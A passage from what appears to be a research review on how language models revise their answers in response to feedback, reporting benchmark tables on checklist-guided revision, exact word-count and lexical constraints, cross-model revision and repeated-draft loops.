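| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.5% | 18.7% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1% | 5.8% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

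No model gained more than 2.6 points without guidance. When models were given guidance, their ability to use feedback didn't closely follow the quality of their first answers. For example, GPT-5 started 9 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 but finished 19 points behind.

The guided results may exaggerate how well the models act on criticism. Most of the checklists come from reference answers, so an item can give away part of the answer. The filter in *Feedback Friction* was meant to prevent this.

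In another test, Lee and colleagues gave two models the full checklist during revision but didn't tell them which items they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2%. For both models, knowing the criteria therefore accounted for roughly 70% of the advantage of guided revision. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can refine their answers but struggle to identify what needs fixing. Another possibility is that the models didn't know what the checklist required. Putting the checklist in the first prompt would have tested this.

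When the feedback covered only half of the checklist, the models fixed the items it mentioned but still struggled with the others. Good feedback on one fault doesn't seem to make models look for others.

### Feedback that is always correct

A program can give complete and correct feedback on simple rules such as a word limit. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, used this to test 19 models on three types of task, with 480 cases of each:

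- **Exact length:** write a text with an exact number of words that includes certain words or phrases.
- **Lexical:** use particular words, sometimes at a set position or at the end of a sentence.
- **Compositional:** write a set number of sentences while avoiding certain words or keeping each sentence within a length range.

After each draft, the program lists every remaining violation. For example, it might report that a draft has 127 words, 7 over the target of 120, and that the model should delete 7. The model can revise up to eight times. The same program decides whether the draft succeeds. The table shows success rates for nine of the models, on first drafts and after all eight revisions.

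| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Final mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% → 99.6% | 71.9% → 99.8% | 96.5% → 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% → 99.0% | 52.9% → 98.8% | 98.5% → 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% → 96.2% | 51.3% → 82.3% | 96.9% → 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% → 79.4% | 33.3% → 50.8% | 71.3% → 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% → 88.1% | 16.0% → 42.9% | 56.9% → 86.7% | 72.6% |
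| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% → 43.0% | 47.3% → 65.4% | 91.9% → 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% → 30.0% | 24.6% → 40.2% | 75.0% → 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% → 29.6% | 27.9% → 34.2% | 61.0% → 74.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% → 1.5% | 22.7% → 24.2% | 26.0% → 26.5% | 17.4% |

Poor feedback can't explain these differences. On exact length, all the models started below 8%, yet they finished anywhere from 1.5% to 99.6%.

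The repair rate changed considerably between rounds. On exact-length tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 29% of its failed drafts in the first round, then 45%, 58% and 75% of the remaining failures in the next three, probably because each revision brought the word count closer to the target. Llama 3.1 8B's repair rate on lexical tasks fell from 10% to 2% over the same four rounds.

A revision can meet the exact length target without being good text. Llama 3.1 70B's exact-length success rate falls from 88% to 42% if revisions must also not increase an automatic measure of contradiction between neighbouring sentences. That rule is probably too strict, because even a tiny increase counts as a failure.

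### Isolating the skill of revision

A model might finish ahead because its first drafts were easier to fix. Jiang and colleagues tested this by having different models revise the same drafts for 240 exact-length cases. They paired Llama 3.1 8B with three other models:

| Other model | Llama's drafts, revised by Llama | Llama's drafts, revised by the other model | Other model's drafts, revised by Llama | Other model's drafts, revised by itself |
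|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.2% | 33.8% | 81.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76.2% | 17.1% | 84.6% | 15.8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 76.2% | 12.9% | 85.4% | 8.3% |

Llama did better by 42 to 77 points on identical drafts, so its advantage comes from revision. But some of that advantage depends on the prompt format. In a separate test, Llama's success rate at matching an exact length fell from 79.0% to 47.7% when the researchers used a plain-text format instead of its own chat format.

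To see what goes wrong in a single revision, they kept the text fixed and changed only the target, asking for between 1 and 50 words more or fewer. Let d_t be the number of words above the target after t revisions, and a_t the change that the model then makes. The next error is

d_(t+1) = d_t + a_t

so an exact correction has a_t = −d_t. Suppose a model always makes a fixed fraction g of the requested change. Its error after t rounds is then (1 − g)^t · d_0. With g = 0.5, an excess of 16 words shrinks to 8, 4, 2 and 1. With g = 0 it never changes, and with g = 2 the draft swings between 16 words too many and 16 too few.

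Real models were less regular, but each had its own pattern, which persisted on new texts. The table shows two 8-billion-parameter models before and after *instruction tuning*, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. An edit can count in more than one column, because it can go in the right direction but overshoot so far that the error grows.

| Model | Changed length in the right direction | Didn't change length | Made the error larger |
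|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, before | 30.7% | 46.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1, after | 90.1% | 5.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3, before | 39.1% | 35.9% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3, after | 47.4% | 49.8% | 14.2% |

After tuning, Llama usually followed the request. Qwen made fewer harmful edits, but half the time it left the word count unchanged.

Both tuned models seem to encode whether the draft is too long or too short. Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations, and it identified the direction of the error 88% of the time for both models. That isn't surprising, since the feedback contains this information, but it suggests that Qwen's problem lies in acting on the feedback.

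A good single edit doesn't guarantee success over several rounds. Gemma 2 9B's typical edits were close to the requested size in both directions, yet it finished with a score of only 29.6% on exact length. The curves also predicted behaviour in full runs poorly. Using a separate curve for each model instead of one shared curve reduced the average prediction error by 11%, from 17.45 to 15.54 words. But for six of the nine models, predicting no change was more accurate than using the model's own curve.

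### Repeated drafts

Models repeated an earlier draft exactly in 84.8% of failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of failed lexical runs and 90.2% of failed compositional runs. In each group, about half or more of the failures ended with three identical drafts in a row, even though the program was still listing violations.

The locally run models always chose the most probable next token, which makes repetition more likely, but random sampling didn't solve the problem. In a test on 60 cases, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate barely changed with sampling (83.3% to 83.9%), Gemma 2 9B's rose slightly (36.7% to 38.9%) and Qwen3 14B's fell (18.3% to 13.3%).

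Repetition is also a sign that later rounds will probably fail. Jiang and colleagues studied exact-length runs that were still unsuccessful after four revisions. After adjusting for the current error and other factors, they found that the odds of success in the next four rounds were 0.047 times as high at the most repetitive extreme as with no repetition. If a run without repeats had a 50% chance of succeeding, a similar run at that extreme would have about a 4.5% chance.

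Further revision rarely turned a failed run into a success. When the researchers extended 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded. Llama 3.1 8B produced 10 of those successes in 24 attempts.

One possible cause is the earlier drafts in the prompt. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took exact-length runs in which a draft had just repeated and continued each one twice, once with the full conversation and once with only the task, the current draft and its feedback. Removing the earlier dialogue had these effects, in percentage points:

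| Outcome | Llama 3.1 8B (83 runs) | GLM-4 9B (120 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Next draft differs from all earlier ones | +42.2 | +49.2 |
| Next edit changes length in the right direction | +32.5 | +25.0 |
| Next edit reduces the error | +18.1 | +24.2 |
| Run eventually succeeds | +10.8 | +5.0 |

The models escaped repetition much more often, but most runs still failed. Llama's successes rose from 9 to 18 out of 83 runs, and GLM's from 4 to 10 out of 120. Llama's gain is borderline significant.

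On other tasks, removing the dialogue sometimes made repetition worse. With it removed, Qwen3 14B escaped repetition 31.7 points less often on tasks with sentence-length limits. This is partly because, if the first revision is identical to the first draft, removing the dialogue recreates the prompt that produced the copy. Excluding those cases, Qwen escaped 13 points more often. Final success barely changed either way, so a loop that detects a repeated draft would probably do better to switch to another model than to remove the dialogue.

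### Limits in the strongest models

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 succeeded on about 99% or more of every type of task, so only some models fail to act on exact feedback. Model size only partly predicts which ones. Among Qwen3 models, final success on exact length rose steadily with size, from 1.5% for the 1.7B model to 30.0% for the 32B model, but Llama 3.1 8B did far better than even the 32B model.

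Even the two strongest models needed several rounds of feedback to meet the length requirements. After one exact correction, GPT-5.6 Sol met them in 32.4% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 42.4%. A loop limited to a single revision would have understated how well both models use feedback.

How current models handle criticism of their reasoning is less clear. The planted-error results from Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that strong models usually accept a valid correction. But the evidence that models keep wrong answers they are confident in comes mainly from Llama models and Claude 3.7, and the evidence that they miss faults nobody has pointed out comes from models up to GPT-5. All of these models are well behind the current frontier, so the problems may have shrunk since.

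Some resistance to feedback is desirable because critics can be wrong. On MMLU Pro, o4-mini classified 28–31% of Claude's persistent failures as due to bad feedback, even though the critic had access to the correct answer.
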